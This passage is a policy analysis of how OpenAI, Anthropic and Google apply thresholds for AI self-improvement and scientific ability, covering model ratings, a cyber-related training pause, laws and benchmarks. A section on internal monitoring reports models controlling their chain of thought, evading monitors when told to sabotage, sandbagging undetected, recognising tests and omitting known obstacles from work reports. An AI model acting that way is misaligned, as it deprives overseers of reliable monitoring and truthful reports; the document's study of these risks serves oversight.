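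The argument also depends on what competitors would do, and that may be changing. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that on September 12 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for shared safety standards. If competitors would slow down together, Anthropic's main reason for refusing to pause alone would be much weaker. Strong evidence about every relevant competitor would commit Anthropic to matching their safeguards, but an endorsement falls far short of that. Outside reviewers with access to several companies could provide some of the evidence.

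### The four responses side by side

The table covers only the AI research thresholds. It leaves out measures that companies have adopted for other reasons, such as OpenAI's monitoring since August 2026.

| Company | Security | Release | Internal use | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | High security controls | No specific requirement | No specific requirement, though autonomy may prompt a report on misalignment safeguards | None |
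| OpenAI, Critical | Critical standard, not specified in version 2 | Sufficient safeguards, not specified | Sufficient safeguards during development, not specified | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified the standard |
| Google | SL3 for acceleration and SL4 for automation, or another level it judges adequate | Safety case and internal approval | The same, for high-risk uses | No explicit clause; further development depends on adequate security |
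| Anthropic, own plan | Research projects on security | Better testing for jailbreaks, with no set standard for release | Logging, alignment assessments, and Risk Reports with outside review | Delay only if it has a clear lead or all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
| Anthropic, recommendation to the industry | Roughly SL4 | Strong argument about outside users, including state-backed teams | Strong arguments about insiders and the models themselves | No separate clause |

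## What the companies did when models reached the thresholds

On November 17, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper, less capable GPT-6.2 Sol. It rated Astra High for AI self-improvement and Sol below High. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that the models' other ratings are the same, with both at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. The launch is therefore a rough test of whether the self-improvement rating restricted a model's release. If it did, customers should have had more trouble getting Astra than Sol.

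There is little sign that the companies restricted customers' use of models that reached the AI research thresholds. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented both models for its workplace product, its coding agent Codex and its API, which developers use to build on a model. OpenAI also cut Astra's API price by 20 percent that day, to $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, according to 极客公园's *跑分狂飙，实测翻车，刚发的GPT-6.2暴露了OpenAI的软肋* (2026). The limits that customers did face concerned hacking. EconoTimes reported that the price cut came with stricter cyber safeguards that might affect some vulnerability research and security testing.

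### How OpenAI tests for the High level

OpenAI put all three of its GPT-5.6 models below High for self-improvement, and GPT-6 Astra also fell short of that level in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the company's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model at this level that it was "deploying externally". This leaves open whether a model used only inside OpenAI reached it earlier.

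OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes five tests for its AI research threshold. The company introduced them with GPT-5.6 because models were nearing the top score on one older test and another contained unsolvable problems.

| Test | Task | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | Fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments, which took experienced researchers hours to days | Share of bugs solved |
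| KernelGen 1P | Write fast low-level programs for OpenAI's own hardware | Gain in speed over a baseline, if the program is correct |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one chip | Share of training time saved; the best human solution saves 72.38 percent |
| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small existing model in five hours on one chip | 0 for no gain, 1 for matching the version tuned to follow instructions |
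| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 machine learning problems from public competitions | Rank among strong solutions found with extra computing power |

GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05 percent on the debugging test, equivalent to fixing 32 of the 41 bugs. OpenAI said this was below its "indicative threshold" for High. The next model received the High rating eleven weeks later.

The debugging test is probably the best evidence of the five, because the bugs had delayed OpenAI's own research. The other tasks are smaller or more artificial, and OpenAI cautions that success on NanoGPT does not show that a model can design and run training at the frontier. But even the debugging test is narrower than the threshold's standard of a very capable engineering assistant. A model could fix all 41 bugs and still be a poor assistant on a month-long project, so OpenAI has to use judgment to decide whether a model meets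 the standard.

Customers would not have guessed GPT-6.2 Astra's rating from using it. Several prominent early testers disliked the model. 极客公园 reports that one of them, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, called it the first frontier release from OpenAI since GPT-4.5 without obvious progress. The testers may have been unlucky or unfair, and the model did come second on a broad index of benchmarks. Still, a model can apparently cross a threshold for research ability without seeming much better to people who use it for other work, so public impressions are a poor substitute for the company's own tests.

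### What the rating added

GPT-6.2 Astra already needed OpenAI's High security controls because of its other ratings, and so did Sol. The self-improvement rating therefore added no mandatory safeguards.

The comparison between Astra and Sol is good evidence that the rating did not restrict customers. It is little help in predicting how OpenAI would treat a model rated High only for self-improvement, since no such model has come out.

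OpenAI took some steps beyond the minimum. Mowshowitz reports that it increased its monitoring and checked the model's alignment, and he praises the company for admitting that the model had crossed the threshold. He calls the steps "not nothing" but doubts that they would be enough if it mattered most. The GPT-6.2 card also has a section on how self-improvement could lead to harm, whereas the September card had such sections only for biology and chemistry and for cybersecurity. OpenAI wrote that it had strengthened its internal safeguards against people misusing the models and against models taking unauthorized actions.

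One new measure does affect outsiders. OpenAI strengthened its protection against unauthorized distillation, in which someone trains a model on another model's answers. A rival can use distillation to acquire some of a model's abilities through an ordinary account, without stealing the weights. If the worry is that a model's research skill will spread to developers who have made no safety promises, this protection makes sense alongside securing the weights, although it would be just as useful for protecting OpenAI's business.

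The harder problem is inside the company, where monitoring matters most and seems to be getting less reliable. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. In one test, researchers told models to control that reasoning, for example by thinking about something other than the question. When the chains of thought were about a thousand tokens long, GPT-6 Astra complied 60.9 percent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 percent. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and sometimes evaded the company's internal monitors when researchers asked it to carry out sabotage.

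GPT-6.2 Astra, the first released model with a High rating for self-improvement, was even better than its predecessor at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests. It also showed more signs of recognizing when it was being tested.

Researchers had told the models to evade the monitors, so these results do not mean that the models were sabotaging anything. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol. Monitors do much better when they see a model's actions as well as its reasoning. When OpenAI gave a monitor full access and adapted it to the task, GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model in the same family, almost never evaded it.

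Incomplete reporting is a more ordinary failing, but it may matter as much for research. According to Mowshowitz's summary, both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. If an agent hits a problem while running an experiment and doesn't mention it, the researcher may build the next experiment on a false result. This can happen without the agent having a hidden goal, and a monitor looking for sabotage could easily miss it.

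OpenAI had also started to delegate some of the supervision of training to AI models before any released model was rated High. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. OpenAI could delegate this sensitive work without crossing any threshold because its self-improvement levels do not measure delegation.

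### The Critical rating for cybersecurity

OpenAI reacted much more strongly when GPT-6 Astra approached the Critical level for cybersecurity. To reach that level, a model must be able to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had this ability. Its experts then tested the model on a widely used browser and an operating system. They supervised for safety but gave it no hints, and it could run up to 64 subordinate agents at once. Astra broke out of the browser's protective sandbox in 29 hours. The experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual defenses, so they asked the model to attack the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. In the operating system, it went from limited access to full control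 within 12 hours.

Irregular, an outside tester, reported a milder result. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but never succeeded against a fully hardened target. Irregular may have given the model less time or fewer agents. OpenAI relied on the more alarming evidence, which is to its credit, because it could have used the milder result as an excuse for a lower rating.

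This kind of evidence is also much easier to interpret than anything available for AI research. The browser's developers can confirm whether the exploit works, but no comparable demonstration would show that a model has given every researcher a good assistant.

Before the rating was final, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). During that time it hardened the environments in which models train. On August 28, OpenAI restarted a large paused training run after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but it continued to hold back some smaller experiments.

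OpenAI set new requirements for internal use. It encrypted the saved versions of Astra and restricted access to them. It monitored every use in which the model had tools, using a system that alerted people who could stop the work. New models had to pass alignment tests before employees could use them, and then went through a period of limited use before becoming more widely available as coding agents. OpenAI also paused any work with these models that did not meet the new rules until the work complied.

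### How OpenAI staged the release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, first to a limited set of organizations in its Daybreak cybersecurity program. Axios reported that paying ChatGPT users and developers would get access "in the coming days", but only a small group of trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities.

Ordinary customers received a restricted version. It refused to write exploits that prove a security flaw is real, and safety systems could pause or stop work that looked like an attack. The Next Web (2026) reported that for companies that bought the model for their employees, it was off until an administrator enabled it. OpenAI also extended its monitoring for misaligned behavior to most outside uses in which the model had tools, which it said required significant computing power.

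Astra completed 2.4 percent of the test requests for such exploits with the standard safeguards and 92 percent with the safeguards for approved defenders. Even with the safeguards for approved defenders, it fully completed only 3.5 percent of requests in a separate test that covered more advanced attacks.

OpenAI runs a similar program for biology, in which vetted organizations can get help that the model refuses to give other users. The September card describes no such program for AI research, so any paying user could ask for help with a training run on the same terms as a university laboratory.

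The table compares the two cases, though not quite fairly, because Critical is a higher level than High. The level does not explain the whole difference, however, because OpenAI already required safeguards against misuse for models that were only High in cybersecurity.

| | GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity | GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | Working attacks on real, hardened software | Research engineering tests and judgment |
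| Training | Two-week pause in reinforcement learning on models intended for release | No pause required |
| Security | Encrypted model copies, stricter isolation and access | High controls, already required by other ratings |
| Internal use | Monitoring of all use with tools, alignment tests before access | Heightened monitoring and alignment checks |
| Customers | Staged release, refusals, vetted access for defenders | No apparent limits because of this rating |

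### Whether the pause was a halt

The August pause is the closest thing to a test of OpenAI's promise to halt development of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. The promise also covers self-improvement, so how OpenAI applied it to cybersecurity suggests what might happen if a model became a superhuman researcher.

OpenAI paused earlier than the clause requires, when it only suspected that a model might be Critical. It had restarted its large run by the time it announced the rating in September. Waiting for certainty would have meant training a possibly dangerous model in the less secure environments that had already failed once, in the breach of Hugging Face.

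OpenAI also took the cautious reading, that the clause covers use as well as development, by pausing uses that broke the new rules.

The pause, though, covered only one kind of training, on models that OpenAI planned to release, and lasted two weeks. Campus Technology describes this as temporarily slowing development, which seems more accurate than calling it a halt. OpenAI also wrote the new requirements and decided when it had met them. An internal group reviewed the safeguards for release and made a recommendation, and the company's leaders concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. Outside firms tested parts of the system, and four of them looked for serious jailbreaks and found none, but no outside firm had a veto.

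On September 9, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that an absence of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in every setting. It also explained more clearly which alignment tests it had built only after training the model. It would have been better to include these important qualifications when people were deciding whether to trust the release.

The promise has less force after its first use, because once OpenAI has written the safeguards for a category, later Critical models in that category only have to meet them. In November, OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and launched them together. One of them was Sol, whose predecessor had been rated High eight weeks earlier. This is reasonable if the safeguards work, but it means that the clause gives OpenAI time to write a standard and does not require it to stop for each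 new model at that level.

A halt for self-improvement would probably be harder to carry out, because a superhuman AI researcher's useful work is itself the source of the danger. In cybersecurity, OpenAI could harden its test environments and block exploit requests while the model did other useful work. A two-week halt would also set a company back further. If progress were five times as fast, the company would lose what used to be ten weeks' worth, and any rival that kept going would gain accordingly.

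### Anthropic's crossing and Google's rules

On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met its own AI research threshold. The announcement was not tied to a specific product, so the company could make it without holding back a released model.

The declaration brings Anthropic's two remaining commitments to delay closer to applying, but both still depend on evidence about its competitors. OpenAI's rating a week later would make it difficult to show that no competitor was close, even though OpenAI's High level is much lower than Anthropic's threshold. Nor does anyone have strong evidence that every relevant competitor is being careful. Anthropic can therefore acknowledge crossing the threshold and carry on, as long as it keeps up its reporting and its research on safeguards.

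A similar finding at Google would have larger consequences, because the company would then need a safety case for release and for high-risk internal use. A rating like GPT-6.2 Astra's would not automatically meet Google's definition, because a model can be an excellent assistant before anyone has shown that it speeds up the field.

### Room to do less

OpenAI and Google allow themselves to apply weaker protections if other developers do, and the events of 2026 suggest how these exceptions might work for AI research.

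OpenAI must first confirm that a competitor's safeguards are weaker. This is fairly easy in cybersecurity, because anyone with an account can check whether the competitor's model writes exploits. For self-improvement, OpenAI would have to compare security controls, which outsiders can rarely inspect.

The exception would be a competitor that published the weights of an equally capable model. That model's lack of security would be obvious to everyone, and a thief would have little reason to steal OpenAI's. OpenAI might then be justified in relaxing its security, but the threshold would no longer provide much protection.

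Google's exception concerns security, and OpenAI's treatment of GPT-6.2 Astra could become one of the comparisons Google relies on. Google would then replace SL3, a fairly clear goal, with OpenAI's vaguer list of practices.

### How much the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, turns some of these promises into legal duties. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains its thresholds, how it secures unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of using models internally. It must then follow that framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum beside the cost of training a frontier model. The developer can still change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

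AI research fits poorly within SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers three kinds of incident: a model gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The incident must also contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A model that sabotages its successor might count as evading control, but a model that doubles the pace of research exactly as its developer wants would not. A company could therefore probably leave research acceleration out of its Californian framework and still comply.

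A promise's legal force may therefore depend on which document it appears in. OpenAI's self-improvement thresholds and halt clause are in its Preparedness Framework. If its legal-compliance document, the Frontier Governance Framework, omits any of these promises, a court may treat the omitted ones as voluntary. The attorney general could argue otherwise, because OpenAI describes the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, but a company that wanted a promise to be binding could write it into both documents.

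New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, follows California's SB 53 and likewise leaves developers to set their own thresholds. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to covering AI research by name. Companies that sign it must assess the risk of losing control of a model, and the Code lists models autonomously creating or improving AI systems as a possible cause. A signatory may continue to develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Signing is voluntary, but companies can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act, which is binding and allows fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. The Commission has been able to impose those fines since August 2026. The company still decides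 first which risks are acceptable, and a regulator would have to show that the company's judgment was unreasonable.

A complaint by a group of California nonprofits, as EconoTimes summarizes it, names companies from five groups of developers and asks a court to stop them from building or deploying more capable systems. It also asks the court to stop AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems on their own, which no company's framework forbids outright at any level of ability.

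## Whether general scientific ability can be given a workable threshold

Anthropic's AI research threshold formally covers other "key domains", such as energy, robotics and weapons development. An AI system meets the threshold if it can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in those fields.

As written, this threshold does not cover science in general, since a model that automated paleontology would not cross it. Anthropic also explains how it would recognize a crossing in only one key domain, AI. A model that could run an entire weapons laboratory might not replace Anthropic's research staff or speed up AI progress, although Anthropic could still decide to act.

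For now, Anthropic tests only AI research, partly because that field is easier to assess and partly because faster AI research could speed up every other threat. The first reason will weaken as models and tests improve in other fields. The second will last longer, but it is only a reason to test AI research first. If a model became able to automate weapons research before AI research, Anthropic's tests for this threshold would not detect it.

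### AI research as an early warning

That gap would matter less if models always became good at AI research first. Anthropic's 2024 remark about an early warning suggests they might. The evidence from 2026 is limited and mostly about biology, and doesn't fit that suggestion well.

In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged the model well below its human engineers at AI research and in line with the expected trend. Anthropic also judged that the model fell short of its threshold for developing novel chemical and biological weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It thought that without safeguards, Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The two thresholds are hard to compare, but the weapons judgment seems to have been the closer one. Claude Opus 5 was about as good at AI research as Mythos 5, and Anthropic found that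 it was also not close to replacing the company's researchers.

OpenAI's models show the opposite pattern. GPT-6.2 Astra is rated High for self-improvement, but SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models in biology and no "distinct step change in biological capabilities". Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's own results as a slight decline on the tests for the High biology level and a little progress on those for Critical. He also worries that the model may have recognized the tests and deliberately underperformed, in which case flat scores would mean little.

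So a model can apparently get better in either field without a matching gain in the other. The link could still appear later, because a model that is good at AI research can help build a successor that is better at everything else. GPT-6.2 Astra is too recent to test that idea. But such a warning would be vague, because a company would learn that later models will improve, but not in which science or how soon.

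### What makes the AI research threshold usable

Anthropic has had plenty of trouble applying its AI research threshold, yet AI research has four advantages that most other sciences lack.

The first, as Google argues, is that the developer can test a model on its own work, since outsiders are unlikely to get more out of it. In chemistry or medicine, outsiders probably can, because a drug company has laboratories, unpublished data and experienced chemists, and may get far more out of a model than the developer's tests suggested. The developer can ask its customers how much a model helps, but those who matter most won't answer. METR took some reassurance from the lack of public reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had automated a field, but a secret weapons program would not report its success.

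AI research also has a baseline, because developers release many models a year and researchers can compare them on the same benchmarks. Other sciences have no common scale, and their most important results are rare, which makes a change of pace hard to see. If a field produces an average of four major discoveries a year, arriving at random, it will produce eight or more in about one year in twenty by chance alone. A company that watched twenty such fields for a doubling would therefore expect about one false alarm a year. It could wait for several years of data, but the warning would then be late.

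Many experiments in AI research need only computers and take hours or days. In a post about laboratory work, OpenAI said that AI's progress had been most visible in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science, where people can rigorously check ideas without physical experiments. Most advances in biology depend on laboratory work. OpenAI and Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up, tested GPT-5 in this setting by having it improve a procedure for cloning DNA over several rounds of real experiments. They deliberately chose a simple system. Other tests, such as a drug trial or a prototype power plant, can take years.

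People disagree about how long experiments will remain a bottleneck. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has suggested that simulation may soon replace many of them. Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* disputes this and argues that the company misunderstands how biology advances. If experiments stay slow, a threshold for general science will be harder to test but less urgent, because people will have more time to notice a dangerous line of research.

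The last advantage is the most important, because oversight takes time and so speed is itself part of the danger in AI research. In most sciences, doubling the pace of research would be welcome. Whether faster energy research threatens anyone depends on what people invent and who gets it first, and a measure of acceleration doesn't distinguish a cheap battery from a new explosive. A threshold for general science would also have to specify the harmful use, which would make it mostly a threshold for that use.

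### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI has not published an assessment of general scientific ability against its five criteria for a Tracked Category. The ability plausibly meets some of them but fails at least one.

It is easy to find a plausible path to severe harm, since a model that is good at forming hypotheses and designing experiments could help a team create a new pathogen. A skeptic would reply that OpenAI already tracks biology, so a general category would add nothing. The best answer is OpenAI's own reason for testing models' creativity in computational biology, which is that it thinks such creativity could lead to dangerous research that is "hard to anticipate" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). This supports a general category, because nobody can write a threshold for a specific danger that nobody has thought of. But the argument fails the criterion,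 because nobody can identify a causal path to such a danger either.

General scientific ability does worst on measurability. OpenAI requires tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". A company can test whether a model is good at science, but a model might get much better at science without becoming more dangerous. This is a problem even within biology. Anthropic found that Claude could outperform specialists on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, including questions in their own specialties. It still concluded that a quiz was not enough, and that judging the risk required tests that involved real people and closely resembled the threat. General scientific ability isn't tied to a particular threat that such a test could resemble.

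The severity criterion is easier to meet, since OpenAI thinks a new pathogen could kill millions of people. The criterion's alternative bar, economic damage, is less clear. A very cheap source of energy could reduce the value of oil and gas companies by hundreds of billions of dollars, but most people would consider it progress. Someone who shares Anthropic's concern about the balance of power might still worry about it.

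Whether the harm is net new depends on who uses the model. OpenAI asks whether the same kind of actor could have done the same thing, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of 2021. The harm is clearly net new if a team of ten can suddenly do the work of a state laboratory, but hardly so if a state laboratory reaches a dangerous result a year early. "General scientific ability" doesn't specify a user, so reasonable people could answer differently depending on which one they had in mind.

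Under the final criterion, harm from general science would rarely be immediate, because a discovery usually takes years to become a weapon or a product. The harm may be impossible to remedy, because people can't take back knowledge once it has spread, though they can often build defenses. General science would meet this criterion under the lenient standard that OpenAI applied to self-improvement, but a strict reading would probably exclude both general science and self-improvement.

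General scientific ability would fit better among OpenAI's Research Categories, which already include nuclear and radiological weapons. Putting it there would commit OpenAI to studying the ability, and to publishing summaries where feasible, without restricting anyone's use of it.

### Tests of scientific research

OpenAI has already begun some of this work in biology. Its system card for GPT-6.2 describes three exploratory tests, which Turner quotes at length.

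| Test | What the model does | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Bio-Probe | Estimates the probability that an experiment will support a hypothesis | Uses only 21 experimental results, from seven academics |
| EUREKA-Bench | Develops new methods for prediction tasks in computational biology, such as protein stability; OpenAI grades accuracy and novelty separately | Involves no laboratory work |
| Sequitur Research's lab automation test | Plans and runs several weeks of simulated laboratory work to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, with no help after the start | Assumes an advanced, well-equipped laboratory |

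Bio-Probe comes closest to testing scientific judgment, because a researcher who can predict results knows which experiments are worth running. The academics had not shared their results publicly, so a model can't have memorized the answers. But 21 results are too few for a company to base a threshold on. If a model predicted 15 correctly, or 71 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 50 to 86 percent, which barely rules out guessing.

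Even with a precise score, a developer would have to decide what level is concerning. OpenAI wrote that it does not yet have such a level for the lab automation test, so a model could complete the whole simulated project and OpenAI would still have to decide what that implied.

Other tests cover less glamorous parts of research. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) describes a test of judgment in computational biology, such as deciding whether a pattern is real or noise and what to do next. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 routine tasks in which models interpret raw laboratory data. Such data includes failed experiments and conflicting observations, which published figures may leave out.

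Scores on tests like these vary a lot, even within biology. *LifeSciBench* covers 750 tasks in the life sciences, each with an expert-written scoring guide. The best of the five models tested, GPT-Rosalind, passed 36.1 percent of them, and the best pass rate was below 20 percent on more than a third of the tasks. BioMysteryBench, which Anthropic built to test investigations of biological data, looks much easier. Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026) puts the top three models at about 81, 80 and 79 percent in November. The tests used different models, and LifeSciBench is several months older, so some of the gap probably reflects progress. Still, if a company based its threshold on one of these tests, its choice of test would largely determine when its models crossed the threshold.

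Laboratory results are more convincing than benchmark scores. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reports that the company's general-purpose models designed proteins that showed evidence of binding to five targets in laboratory tests. This is useful scientific work, but it demonstrates only one skill in one field.

Even with good tests for every science, developers would have to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a model scores 98 percent in mathematics and 36 percent in biology. If excellence in any one field is enough, the model crosses the threshold because of its mathematics. If the model must excel in every field, it could be excellent at designing pathogens for years without crossing the threshold, because it was still weak in geology. Averaging the two scores gives 67 percent, which is far from the model's score in either field.

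### Mathematics in 2026

A company could define its threshold by achievement instead of by benchmark scores. In 2025, for example, it might have promised extra safeguards for any model that solved a famous problem that experts had failed to solve for decades. This sounds like a sensible description of extraordinary scientific ability, and outsiders can check whether a model has met it.

Models would have crossed that threshold in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published when the model was released in September, reports that it had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The model also scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. In November, Claude was used to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

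It is hard to say what catastrophe these results made more likely. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to paying customers with restrictions aimed at hacking and biology. Under the imagined threshold, the model would have needed further safeguards because of the mathematics, and it isn't clear what harm they would have prevented. Despite the mathematical results, OpenAI rated the model below High for self-improvement, its category for AI research.

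One possible argument for the threshold is that a model that solves hard mathematical problems might break encryption, much of which depends on problems that people believe are too hard to solve. This is a serious concern, but a company can test for it directly by having the model attack encryption systems as part of its cybersecurity testing.

A better defense is that mathematical breakthroughs are a sign of general reasoning ability, which is dangerous elsewhere, but strength in mathematics was a poor guide to which other fields had become dangerous. GPT-6 Astra reached Critical for cybersecurity at around the same time, so a mathematics threshold might have seemed a useful warning there, though much less so in biology. OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to look for dangerous new ideas in a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards, and they found that the model struggled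 to combine known biological concepts into creative or novel threats. The experts used simple, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialized knowledge, so a skilled team might have got more out of it.

Another weakness of thresholds based on achievement is that, like Google's acceleration level, they can't prompt safeguards before people have started using a model. It is also difficult to decide how much the model contributed to an achievement. According to Understanding AI, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. A company would have to specify how much human guidance and computing power it allowed, or the same model could cross the threshold with one researcher and not with another.

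### Replacing scarce specialists

Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is already a more workable test of research ability. A model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model to design and deploy such a weapon without recruiting one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise need. The work includes designing the agent, checking that it works, preparing it for use and spreading it.

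The footnotes make the threshold much more precise than "good at science". The weapon must have the potential to do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The team might have millions of dollars and support from people with recent doctorates from top programs. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

This is still a threshold for research skill, because nobody can look up how to make a weapon that doesn't exist yet. But unlike a general threshold, it specifies the harm, the user, the baseline and the part of the work that currently stops people. Anthropic can therefore ignore even exceptional mathematical ability unless it helps with the weapon. OpenAI's Critical level for biology is similar, since a model can reach it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model can also reach it by completing the full engineering or synthesis process for a biological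 threat without human help.

Narrowing the field doesn't make the threshold easy to test. *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, found that Anthropic's conclusion depended mostly on exercises in which experts and non-experts tried to get strategic judgment, original ideas and reliable technical guidance from the model. The model fell short. The newest automated test that the reviewers knew of, a task in designing RNA sequences, dated from May. Exercises with experts are probably the right evidence, since they resemble the real threat, but they are slow and depend on a few people's opinions. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 was below the threshold "with some uncertainty".

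The wording has also changed, as it has for AI research, with Anthropic rewriting the threshold in May 2026. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the earlier version was about helping moderately resourced teams with expert support, and Anthropic described the change as a clarification. The new version is easier to apply because it specifies the bottleneck. It may also be harder to cross, since a model could greatly help a moderately resourced team without replacing a world-leading specialist.

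*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* points out that Anthropic added protections against novel weapons to Mythos 5 and its general-access version, Fable 5, although it had concluded that both models were below the threshold. The post proposes intermediate warning levels based on how many bottlenecks a model removes. For example, a model that could reliably design an agent but not test it might reach the first level. These levels would make decisions about models near the threshold more predictable. However, some bottlenecks matter more than others, so a model that removed three easy ones might add less risk than one that removed the hardest.

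A boundary around one field can also be unclear in practice. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes the range of biology questions that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model as sometimes comically broad. LobsterBlog's *The Guardrail Moved Both Ways* reports that Anthropic later cut these refusals by 85 percent. Separating dangerous work from the rest of science would be even harder than doing so within biology.

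It also matters that Anthropic's threshold describes what a model can do. An American executive order, since rescinded, instead tried to single out biology by setting a lower threshold of computing power for models trained mainly on biological sequences (Peppin et al., 2025). Training data and computing power are easy to check, but a rule for specialized models would not cover OpenAI's general-purpose models, which can now design proteins too.

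The same approach could work in other fields where scarce expertise is the main obstacle to a catastrophe. It suits nuclear weapons less well, because a team with all the expertise it needed would still need enriched uranium or plutonium. For energy research, it is hard to say what catastrophe a threshold would guard against. However many fields a company covered, it would still have no threshold for unforeseen dangers, which remains the best reason to keep developing broader tests such as EUREKA-Bench.

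## Whether a security-first response suits general scientific ability

A company whose model passed its chosen test of general scientific ability would still have to decide how to respond. The simplest precedent is OpenAI's High level for self-improvement, where the company protects the model's weights but does not restrict customers' access. That response works for science only if the danger comes mainly from people who would have to steal the model to use it.

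### What security does about each route

People who want to misuse a model's scientific skill can steal the weights, use the model as customers, or work at the company that built it.

Securing the weights directly addresses theft, but how much that matters depends on what else the thief needs. A thief who wants to do AI research still needs the computing power to train a successor, while one who wants help with chemistry can use the model as soon as it is running.

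Securing a model's weights does almost nothing to limit what customers can do with it, because they receive the model's answers without having access to the weights. A rival can even copy an ability through distillation, by training its own model on those answers. *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (Vicens and Baptista, 2026) reports that Anthropic accused Chinese competitors of hacking attempts meant to extract Claude's capabilities.

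Security measures help a little inside the company by limiting which employees can use a model and recording what they do. Internal use is a central worry in AI research, where how a model is set up may matter as much as the model itself. Krystal Jackson asks which configurations of self-improving AI call for stronger safeguards in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*.

Internal use has seemed less dangerous in other sciences because most AI developers have far more computing power than laboratory equipment. Google judges that background checks and access restrictions already deal adequately with insiders who might misuse a model for weapons, hacking or manipulation. That judgment may need revisiting as developers begin experimental work. Anthropic now has its own biology laboratory (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic opens AI-powered biology research lab*).

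| Route | AI research | General science | What securing the weights does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft | The thief needs enough computing power to train a successor | The thief needs enough to run the model, plus whatever the field requires, such as a laboratory | Prevents it, if the security is strong enough for the attacker |
| Use through the product | Few customers could train a frontier model | Many customers already have a laboratory | Almost nothing |
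| Use inside the company | The developer is the best-placed user, and its models may corrupt their successors | The developer has few laboratories, if any | A little, by limiting and recording staff access |

### A state that steals the model

A government with a secret weapons program, competent scientists, several laboratories and a modest data center might steal a model that is excellent at research in general and run 1,000 copies. If each copy produced a million tokens a day as it read papers, planned experiments and interpreted results, the total would be a billion tokens a day. At RAND's 2024 estimate of about half a cent per thousand tokens, this would cost $5,000 a day, or $1.8 million a year. A newer model may cost more to run, but even at the $40 per million tokens that OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Astra's output, the annual bill would be under $15 million.

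Almost any government could afford that, so computing power would hardly hold this program back.

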